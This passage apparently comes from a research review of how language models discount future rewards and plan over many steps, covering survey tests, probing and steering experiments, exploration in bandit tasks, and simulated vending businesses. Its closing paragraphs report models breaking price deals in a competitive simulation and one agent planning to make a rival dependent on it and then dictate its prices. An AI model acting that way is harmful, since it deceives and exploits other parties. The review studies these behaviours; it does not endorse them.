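*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest set of measured rates, covering 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The prompt asks the model, acting as an adviser, to choose for a user between $100 right now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its thinking. The researchers asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the runs.

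As the later amount rises, a perfectly consistent chooser switches at a single point from never taking it to always taking it. For each model, the researchers found the interest rate whose switch point best matched the model's choices, then calculated a reliability score from the remaining mismatch. A model that follows one rate exactly scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 0.80 or more. The table gives the implied annual rates for six of them.

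| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

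These rates are a small fraction of those from 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the later payment once it reached about $110 in a year, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet once it reached about $106. Most of that change had happened by Claude 4 Sonnet, whose overall rate was 6.9%. But newer models were not always more patient. The rate for Google's models rose from 5.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% in Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

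Most of the rates are close to what a person might earn on savings or investments, which is sensible for an adviser. If the user can borrow and lend at 5%, she should take any offer that pays more than 5% for waiting, however patient or impatient she is. A low score in this test may therefore reflect financial knowledge more than patience.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models could do the arithmetic. They told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted to apply, and offered amounts just above and just below the break-even point. The models chose correctly between 94% and 100% of the time. This makes it less likely that difficulty with compound interest affected the main results, although a model that can do the calculation on request may not do it unprompted.

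Comparing the rates by delay gives a rough check for present bias, which would make the one-month rate higher than the one-year rate. It was higher in 14 of the 16 models. But the amounts behind these rates are tiny. At one month, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 24.8% means it switched at about $102.09, and GPT-5's 5.4% means it switched at about $100.45.

GPT-4o is the most useful case because Mazeika and colleagues had found that a hyperbola fit its choices. A hyperbola does not fit its EconEvals rates, which halve between one and six months and then stay level. With k = 0.07 a year, for example, a hyperbola gives rates of 7.0%, 6.9%, 6.8% and 6.0% for the four delays. The beta-delta formula fits far better. With a constant rate of 5.5% and a β of 0.994, it gives 12.7%, 6.7%, 6.1% and 5.6%, close to the actual figures. Even for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rates fall most steeply, β is about 0.987.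 The pooled human estimate for money was 0.938, so if these models have a present bias, it is much smaller than the average person's.

This pattern may not be a bias. Fish and colleagues suggest that models account for the cost of switching to a later payment. GPT-4o's rates would look almost the same if it simply required 5.5% interest plus an extra 60 cents for the inconvenience of waiting. Offered $100 now or $105 in a month, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave a similar reason in one of its 20 answers. It chose the $100 on the grounds that $5 was too little for waiting a month and keeping track of a future payment.

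The hyperbola also implies that the annual rate falls with every extra year of waiting, but in 12 of the 16 models it rose between one year and five. This could happen if the models' answers reflect growing uncertainty over the years about whether the money will arrive, but the test did not examine the cause.

Other work, using smaller models, found less consistent choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether models obeyed basic rules of consistent choice, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Models broke these rules less often when they wrote out their thinking before answering. Models that answered without doing so broke the rules so often that the researchers left them out of the later analysis of preferences.

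That analysis mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese Qwen family. With thinking switched on, the model chose between gambles almost exactly by their average payoff. Yet Tak and colleagues list "a limited representation of monetary depreciation" among the ways models still differed from people, so orderly choices about risk evidently did not guarantee human-like choices about delay.

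Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard psychological questionnaire. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay of up to about six months, and the answers yield a value of k per day. By this measure, the models were far more patient than the human controls. Their k was below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the controls' k of about 0.013.

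The result was fragile, though. Reasoning step by step increased what the researchers call present bias in a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but made one with eight billion more patient. Every question includes a payment today, so the questionnaire cannot separate present bias from ordinary impatience, and the increase in the smaller model may just be a higher discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the preference was unstable across contexts, and argue that developers should set it deliberately instead of leaving it to emerge from training.

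### Why the comparison with people reversed

These studies report their results in different units. Converting them all into the value today of $100 due in six months makes them easier to compare:

| Who chose | Value today of $100 in six months |
|---|---|
| People, in dollar experiments cited by Goli and Singh | $88–98 |
| People, as controls for the 27-question questionnaire | $30 |
| GPT-4 in 2023, offered dollars | $68 |
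| Small models in 2026, from the questionnaire | $56–77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in EconEvals | $95 |
| GPT-5 in EconEvals | $97 |

GPT-4 in 2023 and the small models in 2026 valued the payment about equally. GPT-4 looked impatient and the small models patient mainly because the human figures they were compared with differ by a factor of about three. Neither human figure is wrong, since the questionnaire offers small sums and people tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The same behaviour can therefore be described as more or less patient than people's, depending on which people and which sums a researcher uses for comparison.

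GPT-4's $68 and the $95 or more in EconEvals came from different models, prompts and tasks, and no study has varied these one at a time. A different human benchmark cannot explain the gap.

Better models explain part of the difference, at least among the weakest models. GPT-3.5 ignored the amounts on offer, and several models of its generation preferred nothing now to something later. The models in EconEvals rarely make such mistakes. Among models that can do the task, being a generation newer seems to have only a modest effect. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet's overall rate fell by less than five percentage points between versions 3.5 and 4.5, and Gemini's rose. GPT-4o, released about a year after GPT-4, already had a rate of 6.7%, compared with GPT-4's 119% for dollars.

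The prompts may therefore account for much of the difference. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to assume the role of a survey participant, which encourages it to imitate a person. Fish and colleagues asked for a choice on a user's behalf, which encourages financial advice. These requests plausibly call for different answers, whether or not either answer reflects the model's own preference. Ross and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's attitude to gambles changed differently when it played a teenager than when it advised one.

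Reasoning before answering is another likely cause, and the only one tested directly in GPT-4. It more than doubled the share of later payments that GPT-4 accepted, but GPT-4's discount rate was still above 100%, so reasoning alone cannot explain the whole fall. Reasoning also does not always have an effect in the same direction, as the results for the two small models in the questionnaire study show.

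Superficial changes to the prompt matter less than they used to. Fish and colleagues repeated their test on six models, giving the user one of 36 different names. Differences between the models explained 97.9% of the variation in the estimated rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. But adding a name is a much smaller change than translating the question or giving the model a different role, so the test doesn't show that the large effects of 2023 have disappeared.

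A newer format would help resolve some of this. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses 768 prompts in which a user says they have been offered one sum now or another later and asks which to choose. The prompts combine eight ratios between the two sums with 12 delays and eight scales. For example, one prompt might offer $100 now or $110 later, and another $1,000 now or $1,100 after the same delay. Because the return on waiting is the same, any difference between the model's answers would be due to the size of the sums. The study also counts "it depends" as an answer, which a test that forces a choice would miss. That answer is often the best advice for a user whose debts and savings are unknown.

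### What a test for preference reversal requires

None of the money studies described so far tests for a preference reversal. Such a test requires offering the same wait between payments twice, once with the smaller payment due now and once with both payments far in the future. Ross and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues, EconEvals and the 27-question questionnaire all include an immediate payment in every choice, while Goli and Singh never include one.

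Even if a hyperbola with k = 0.15 a week describes every choice between money now and money later, the second question is still necessary. The formula correctly predicts choices in which both payments are a year away only if the chooser discounts each payment separately, according to its distance from today.

Suppose one chooser discounts each payment in this way, while another looks only at the time between the two payments and asks for an extra 15% of the smaller payment for each week between them. When one payment is immediate, the time between the payments is the same as the later payment's distance from today, so the two choosers always agree. To give up $100 now, both would need more than $115 in a week or more than $160 in four weeks, so both refuse $110 in a week. Because their choices are identical, the same hyperbola fits both perfectly.

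When both payments are a year further away, the first chooser reverses her preference and picks the $110, as the hyperbolic chooser with the same k did earlier. The second still needs more than $115 to wait the one week between payments, so takes the $100 again. A language model that works out the interest earned between the two dates would behave like the second chooser, and a hyperbolic curve like GPT-4o's cannot rule out this behavior.

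The benchmark of Malberg and colleagues includes the missing question in its paired test for hyperbolic discounting. At least some of the models they examined shifted in the human direction, but this does not establish that the shift is common or large. In the OLMo and T5 models of Itzhak and colleagues, average scores on the same test were close to zero, and one was slightly negative. A negative score points to the opposite of present bias (a β above one), which some people may also have, according to *Temptation* (2024).

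Even a high score in the paired test would leave two explanations open. The model might subtract a flat amount from the value of any delayed payment, such as the 60 cents that would account for GPT-4o's rates. This would affect the comparison when only one payment is delayed, but cancel out when both are. Or the model might treat the payer as possibly unreliable, in which case its choices can shift even though its plans are consistent.

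Separating these explanations would take a test in which time passes, as it did for the students in the Chinese classrooms. A chatbot that answers two hypothetical questions in separate sessions has no earlier plan to abandon. A researcher could instead have a model with a memory choose between two future payments, let it carry on with other work, and offer the choice again when the earlier payment falls due. The prompt could also state that both payments are guaranteed and will arrive automatically, to rule out doubt about being paid and the effort of collecting the money. If the model still abandoned its plan, it would show the inconsistency that matters most for a system carrying out long projects.

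### Estimating patience from moves in a game

A survey question gives the model both sums and both dates, but in most real decisions the model has to work out the later consequences for itself. A short-sighted choice might then come from a high discount rate or from not looking ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts offer a way to separate these causes in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026).

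They had models play three games in which players who pursue their own gain can leave the group worse off, such as drawing on a shared resource that runs down. A model called the Preference-Behavior Model then estimates what a player values together with how it chooses. One of its parameters is a discount factor δ, applied in each round:

value of a move = immediate gain + δ × value of the best position it can lead to

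Another parameter, ω (omega), is the probability that the player considers only the immediate gain and ignores later rounds. When δ is zero, ω makes no difference, because the player gives later rounds no weight anyway. At intermediate values, the two parameters produce different patterns of choices. Suppose restraint loses a player 2 points now and gains her 5 in the next round, while the alternative gains her nothing. A player with δ = 0.5 and ω = 0 values restraint at −2 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, which is more than 0, so she chooses it every time. A player with δ = 1 and ω = 0.5 sees a net gain of 3 when she looks ahead and a loss of 2 when she doesn't, so she chooses restraint about half the time. Observing many rounds therefore helps distinguish discounting, which produces consistent choices, from occasional failures to look ahead, which make choices vary.

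Abels and colleagues found that their full model predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning. This suggests that language models do not always plan perfectly in such games, but it doesn't show that short-sightedness is the reason. The full model also allows for random slips, a habit of repeating the last move and several other imperfections, any of which could explain its better predictions.

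The researchers also compared the games with 15 standard questionnaires and economic tasks. The values a model appeared to hold in those did not consistently predict how it played, but estimates from one game did help predict play in another. The questionnaires covered selfishness, fairness and concern for the environment, so the result is not direct evidence about patience, but it is a reason for caution about survey measures in general. A model that accepts 5% a year on a user's behalf may still neglect the later rounds of a game when it has to discover for itself that they matter.

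## Where a time preference sits in a network and what shifts it

Researchers often can't tell from a model's choices why it favours a sooner or a later reward. When the full network is public, they can also look inside it for activity that correlates with short-term or long-term answers, then alter that activity to see whether the answers change.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without writing out its reasoning first. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers. These lists pass through 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, another step processes each token separately, and both add their results to the lists. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

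### Reading and swapping activity

A probe is a small formula that reads something from these numbers. The one used here is

P(long-term) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of numbers at one layer, w gives each number a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples, then test the probe on examples it has not seen.

The examples were questions with a short-term and a long-term answer, neither of which mentioned time. In one, an organisation could focus on firefighting and troubleshooting or on building its culture and capabilities. The researchers gave the model each question with one answer attached, and fitted a probe at every layer to classify the answer as short-term or long-term. Accuracy was about 80% at layer 0, passed 95% around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. Probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed near 50%, so the original probes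 were picking up a real difference. The layer 26 probe also scored above 95% on questions that did mention time, such as whether to aim for products that can ship this quarter or technologies that matter in 20 years.

These probes show that the network distinguishes short-term from long-term ideas, not that it prefers either. The researchers supplied the answers, and a model with no preference could also tell them apart. The 80% at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to combine words, suggests that much of the difference can be detected from individual words.

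Activation patching tests what causes a choice. The researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copy part of the activity from the first run into the second, and measure how far the choice moves. If y is the strength of the model's lean towards the option it favoured in the first run, then

recovery = (y after patching − y in second run) / (y in first run − y in second run)

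Suppose the lean is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second, and copying one layer's attention output from the first run into the second raises the second's lean to 0. The recovery is 4/8, or 0.5. Copying in the other direction gives a matching measure of disruption, the share of the first run's lean that the second run's activity removes.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched 71 pairs of prompts about household investments, such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Attention in layer 24 mattered most, with a disruption of about 0.56, followed by attention in layer 21 and then the other processing step in layers 35 and 31. The researchers combined these results with the probes and two sets of estimates that needed less computation, and placed the model's time preference in layers 17 to 35.

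That is more than half the network, so the preference is localised only loosely. The same layers also carry other information, since another probe on them predicted with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic already contained an error. The preference may be harder to localise in larger models. Across nine Qwen3 models, attention always mattered most about 60 to 70% of the way through the network. But copying a single layer's attention output recovered around 0.9 of the choice in the smallest models and only 0.2 to 0.3 in those with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because some of them barely distinguished the two prompts to begin with.

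### Steering the answer

Steering adds a fixed push to the activity while the model is answering:

h becomes h + α × v

Here v is the direction that the layer 26 probe associates with long-term answers, and α sets the steering strength, with negative values steering towards short-term answers. The researchers measured the effect as the log-probability of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, averaged across questions. This score was 0.17 without steering and 1.39 with α = 50 at layer 22. The increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 (e^1.22). On a typical question with only these two answers, the probability of the long-term answer would rise from 54% to 80%.

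Steering also changed free-form answers. When the researchers asked for advice to a team facing a major organisational challenge, steering towards the long term produced text about resilience and shared purpose, while steering towards the short term produced text about urgency and deadlines. At a steering strength of 60 in either direction, the text became incoherent.

The push worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26. With α = 20, the score was 0.72 at layer 19 and only 0.40 at layer 26. The likely reason is that the model has mostly turned information about time into a choice by layer 26, so the result is easy to read there but hard to change. In a pair of prompts that the researchers examined closely, copying the activity at layer 18 recovered almost none of the choice, while copying it at layer 19 recovered about half. Much of the conversion then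 happens through attention in layers 21 to 24, so a push at layers 19 to 22 comes early enough to influence it.

Another, more mundane reason may be that the numbers in a network usually grow as each layer adds to them, so the same push is proportionally weaker in later layers. Scaling the push to the activity at each layer would test this.

No one has yet shown that steering changes a model's discount rate. The researchers asked the steered model about priorities and plans, but did not measure how much larger a later payment had to be for the model to choose it over an earlier one.

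Other work did link steering to discount rates, but it steered models' attitude to risk. Leng and Nguyen reported in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (July 2025) that several models represent this attitude along a single direction, which they found with a probe trained on risk-averse and risk-seeking answers. Steering a model towards risk seeking changed its choices between lotteries, as expected, but also lowered its discount rate, while steering it towards risk aversion raised the rate. The same steering had only a weak effect on how much money a model kept when dividing a sum with someone else, and the effect varied between models.

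Risk aversion tends to go with patience in people, but with impatience in the models. The full title of the 2025 abstract nevertheless ended with "Mirrors Human Biases". Leng (2026) dropped those words in a talk on the work the following January, and suggested that risk and patience are connected differently in models than in people. One possible explanation is that models treat a delayed payment as a gamble on whether it will arrive. A less risk-averse model would then choose to wait more often.

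How researchers choose the direction also matters. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B with directions derived from its own choices between gambles, and compared these with a direction derived from words about risk and safety. No one has published a similar comparison for patience. It would help distinguish a change in preference from a change in vocabulary.

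Some models may also have no orderly time preference to shift. Tak and colleagues had models choose between roughly $25 to $85 later and a smaller sum sooner. A higher premium or a shorter wait should make the later payment more attractive, but most models' choices did not follow this pattern, including those of several models that reasoned first. Steering the models towards sadness did not reliably produce this pattern.

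### The deadline test

A network can also represent time well but choose badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and told them to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon. When the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

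| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, version without thinking | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, original version | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 82% |

The small model whose layers the researchers had mapped chose the payment that would arrive too late in about half of cases. At these three horizons, it nearly always chose whichever option came first, and swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. The phrase "greatest benefit for this time horizon" leaves some room for interpretation, but the right answer does not depend on the order of the options under any interpretation.

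The model's choice depended on the position of the options, even though its internal activity represented the deadline. At the end of the user's message, that activity arranged time horizons in order from seconds to centuries, but the activity preceding long-term choices still overlapped with the activity preceding short-term ones. The two had separated a few tokens later, by the start of the model's answer.

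In 95 to 100% of cases, several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that would arrive in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule of taking the earlier payment whenever the horizon is under ten years. The payments were set at six months and ten years, so this rule gives the right answer at every horizon from six months upwards, and the results can't establish that the models use it. Better evidence comes from horizons of 20 and 50 years, where both payments arrive in time but the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options. Moving the later payment to three years would help show whether the models follow the rule or understand the deadline.

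The models that failed chose the distant payment too often, so none of these mistakes is short-termism. With a five-year horizon, the original Qwen3-4B chose the distant payment in 92% of cases. A test that counted only how often a model makes that choice would have rated it very far-sighted.

### What wording and roles can do

Changing a model's patience doesn't require access to its internals. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and then gave them eight choices. The later option was always 20 cents in four weeks, while the sooner one, paid in one week, fell from 20 cents to 13 in steps of one cent. Each model stated the question at which it would first choose to wait. The researchers converted this into a discount factor δ for the three-week gap and defined

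manipulability = δ with the future-oriented prompt − δ with the present-oriented prompt

The test measures a discount factor, δ, from 0.62 to 0.95, with higher values meaning more patience. A model that prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week has a δ of 0.95. Manipulability, which is how far prompts shift a model's δ, can therefore be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, two models that reason before answering, came near that limit. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

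However, the scale is very coarse. Anyone with an annual discount rate below about 143% should give up 19 cents to get 20 three weeks later. A model that applied any of the rates measured in EconEvals would score 0.95 without being told to think of the future. The measure therefore mostly captures how impatient a model becomes when told to focus on the present, and a low score could come from a model that sticks to a sensible choice. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers to the same question were scattered.

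DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also responded to roles, becoming more patient as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a national disaster. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference to any of the 12 models.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers. A DeepSeek model that had switched at the seventh question, and at the fifth on another occasion, replied that it had simulated a likely human response, and cited research on hyperbolic discounting. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but this one is plausible, because the model may have learned from textbooks what people are said to do in such experiments and reproduced it.

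Roles can have much larger effects. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a version of the marshmallow test, an experiment in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. In each simulated minute, the model could eat for one point or keep waiting for two points at the end. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for a model playing a child than for one playing an adult. A model told that it craved sweets was also far more likely to eat early than one with a neutral attitude. When the model was given neither an age nor an attitude to sweets, it waited until the end in nearly every run.

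The same role can also push similar models in opposite directions. The 27-question money questionnaire became well known through a study comparing heroin users with other people. For this reason, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models the role of a heroin user. When the models answered directly, their discount rates rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between the human groups. When they reasoned step by step, the smaller model chose $20 today over $400 in a week. The larger one chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, reasoning that delay might help its recovery. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. The smaller model seems to have drawn on human stories of craving, and the larger one on stories of recovery.

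Prompts can also shift the time preferences of newer models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They varied the order of the questions and options, and changed half the amounts in case the models had memorised the originals. Adding a sentence that asked the model to imagine being under pressure raised k, the measure of impatience, 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed a first set of answers. For a model with a k of 0.0016 a day, the value that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found for Claude and Gemini, a 12.6-fold rise would give 0.020, between the human controls (0.013) and the heroin users (0.025).

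Ozer and Nti take the gap between the two conditions as a sign that models respond to cues in the conversation rather than having a stable trait. Someone who asks the same questions again, this time "under pressure", seems to expect different answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them.

### Inheriting a repertoire

One sentence in the prompt can multiply a model's discount rate by 12, which suggests that training gives the model a range of human time preferences rather than one fixed rate. A model learns from human text how children, ministers and people in recovery are said to behave, and the prompt influences which of these patterns it follows.

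Role-playing tests cannot establish how a model behaves when nobody assigns it a role. Tests without a persona are more informative about that, and they show only weak signs of impatience inherited from humans. Gemini's agents waited when they had no persona, and most models in EconEvals accepted a delay in return for little more than ordinary interest on savings. A model may have learned a great deal about human short-termism and still show little of it by default.

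People's time preferences can also change, so changeability alone doesn't set models apart. Ozer and Nti cite a 2013 experiment by Kidd and colleagues in which children's waiting in the marshmallow test depended partly on whether they trusted the experimenter to keep the promise. The children had a reason to change their behaviour, because an unreliable promise is worth less, whereas asking a model to imagine pressure doesn't make a later payment smaller or less certain.

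A measured discount rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt. A developer can set an assistant's patience through the prompt, but so can anyone else who writes part of what the model reads. During a long task, that text accumulates reports of failure, complaints and approaching deadlines, so a model that was patient in a new conversation may become less patient.

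## Short-sighted behaviour in agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that acts repeatedly through tools, for example by running code or placing orders, and sees the results. Even an agent that values later rewards as much as immediate ones can neglect later consequences if it looks only a few steps ahead when it plans.

### How a good-looking step can end badly

Suppose an agent makes two moves, and its goal is the highest total score. Its first move is either A, worth 5 points, or B, worth 2. After A the best second move is worth 1 point, and after B it is worth 10.

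- A: 5 + 1 = 6
- B: 2 + 10 = 12

An agent that compares only the first moves picks A and gets half the points it could have had, even though it values later points as much as early ones. An agent that looked at both moves would pick A only if 5 + δ > 2 + 10δ, which requires a discount factor δ below one third. An observer who assumed the agent had looked ahead would therefore think it was extremely impatient.

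Poor memory could lead to the same choice if the agent had learned what follows B and then lost that information. A researcher can tell these causes apart by changing what the agent sees. Showing it the totals for both branches would change the choice of an agent that hadn't looked ahead, but not of one with a δ below one third. Restoring its old notes would help only the forgetful agent. Few experiments make these comparisons cleanly, so the explanation usually rests on indirect evidence.

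Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove that the loss from choosing step by step has no upper limit. If the 10 in the example were a million, the agent would still pick A. Considering more options at once doesn't guarantee a better result. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans, would discard B immediately if it kept eight plans and nine other moves looked better.

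Looking ahead helps, but only as far as the agent looks. For an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, there are tasks in which it loses at least

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 101 steps, an agent that looks four steps ahead can miss 20 such rewards, and one that looks nine steps ahead can miss ten.

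### Traps on the first step

Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a database that links people, places and things by named relations. In an invented example, the question is where the husband of *Frankenstein*'s author studied. The agent starts at the novel and should go to Mary Shelley, then to Percy Shelley, then to Oxford. A link from the novel to the University of Ingolstadt, where its hero studies, looks more relevant to a question about studying but does not lead to the answer.

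For each question, the researchers supplied part of the graph that contained at least one path to the answer, and the agent could see the available moves at every step. Its failures are therefore unlikely to be due to missing information or poor memory.

They then listed every possible first step and labelled some as traps. A trap had to be among the highest-scoring steps when judged on its own, and had to put the answer out of reach or much further away than another first step would. Every question had to have at least one safe first step. The table compares four ways of choosing steps, averaged over three sets of questions.

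| How the agent chose | Fell into a trap on the first step | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search with eight partial paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Looking two steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates paths up to three steps long, has a language model compare where they end, and uses the comparison to revise its estimate of how good the first step is. It then takes one step and plans again. On the hardest set of questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE roughly matched or beat the much stronger GPT-4o choosing step by step, depending on the software around the model.

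The first step mattered most. The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced the agents to start correctly, and every method failed when they forced the agents into a trap.

Short-sighted search explains these results best, because only the way of choosing moves changed, while the goal and the information stayed the same. But the researchers imposed the short-sightedness by requiring the step-by-step agent to take the highest-scoring move. Traps scored highly by definition, so the high failure rate was partly a result of the design. Wang and colleagues treat ordinary reasoning as equivalent to this rule, but a model that reasons freely can write down what might happen two moves later before it acts.

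A second test, on simulated household tasks, also suggests that explicit search isn't always necessary. An agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think first reached 77.4% without explicit search, so training may supply much of the missing foresight.

### Too little exploration

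Trying something new often means a slightly smaller reward now and a larger one later. Suppose one button always pays $5, while an untried one is equally likely to pay $8 every time or nothing every time. The untried button is worth $4 per press on average, so an agent that considers only the next press never tries it. Over 50 presses, the familiar button earns $250. Trying the other button once and then staying with the better one earns either $400 or $245, an average of $322.50.

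In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of paying out. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a version with buttons. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button altogether in more than 60% of runs.

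GPT-4 explored well when its prompt included a hint to explore, room to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each button had produced a reward. None of the many other combinations of model and prompt explored well, including the same set-up without the summary. Much of the poor exploration in 2024 therefore seems to have come from difficulty keeping track of past results, which is closer to poor memory than to impatience.

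*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of short-sighted behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models tried 65% of the buttons on average and the smallest tried 40%. The models tried hardly anything new after the first ten presses. With 20 buttons, even the largest model left 55% untried.

With 20 buttons, it was reasonable to leave many unpressed, because 50 presses are too few to test them all properly and still benefit from what was learned. The two larger models also lost less than UCB, a standard exploration algorithm.

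UCB takes each button's average payout, adds a bonus that is larger for buttons it has tried less, and presses the button with the highest total. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this algorithm, do the calculations and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

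This gap seems to come from a tendency to choose whatever had been rewarded so far, strong enough to override the model's own calculation. Poor memory can't explain it, because the model had just written the right answer. Impatience is also a weak explanation, since the model had already worked out which button to press. The smallest model had a cruder tendency to copy its history. When one button appeared there many times, the model pressed it again 96% of the time, however small its rewards had been. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this copying comes from pretraining.

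Training the smallest model further, by rewarding it for its winnings over 30,000 updates, increased the share of buttons it tried by 12%. Adding a bonus point during training each time it tried a new button raised the share from 50% to 70%. The largest model came close to UCB without further training when the researchers had it try every button once at the start, so it could use the information well once it had it.

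All of these models are old by 2026 standards. Fish and colleagues also found that models explored too little, but in their tests newer models generally did better at tasks such as setting prices over 100 rounds, where an agent has to experiment to learn what customers will pay.

### Running a business for a year

Agents that run simulated businesses have to pay for stock, advertising or research long before any income arrives. The 2026 results show no general reluctance to invest. The strongest models invest heavily, while some weaker ones keep too much cash and others spend it on goods they cannot sell.

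The early results mostly showed models losing track of what had happened. In the first version of Vending-Bench, built by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, models ran a simulated vending machine. According to The Decoder, every model had runs that failed, typically when it wrongly assumed that an order had arrived and then got stuck in a loop or gave up. A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, did not prevent this, so the models were probably misreading their records as well as forgetting them.

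The current version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and about 2,000 turns. The other tests Petersson listed in a talk, *Vending-Bench* (2026), last 175 turns or fewer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a competitive version with three machines on one street, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The two dollar figures aren't directly comparable, because rivals take customers and push prices down.

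GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in that competition and soon sold below it. It might have been giving up later cooperation for quick sales, but it could equally have been deliberately planning to win customers from rivals who kept to the deal. Claude Fable 5 looked further ahead in an earlier run. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, make the competitor dependent on it and then dictate its prices.

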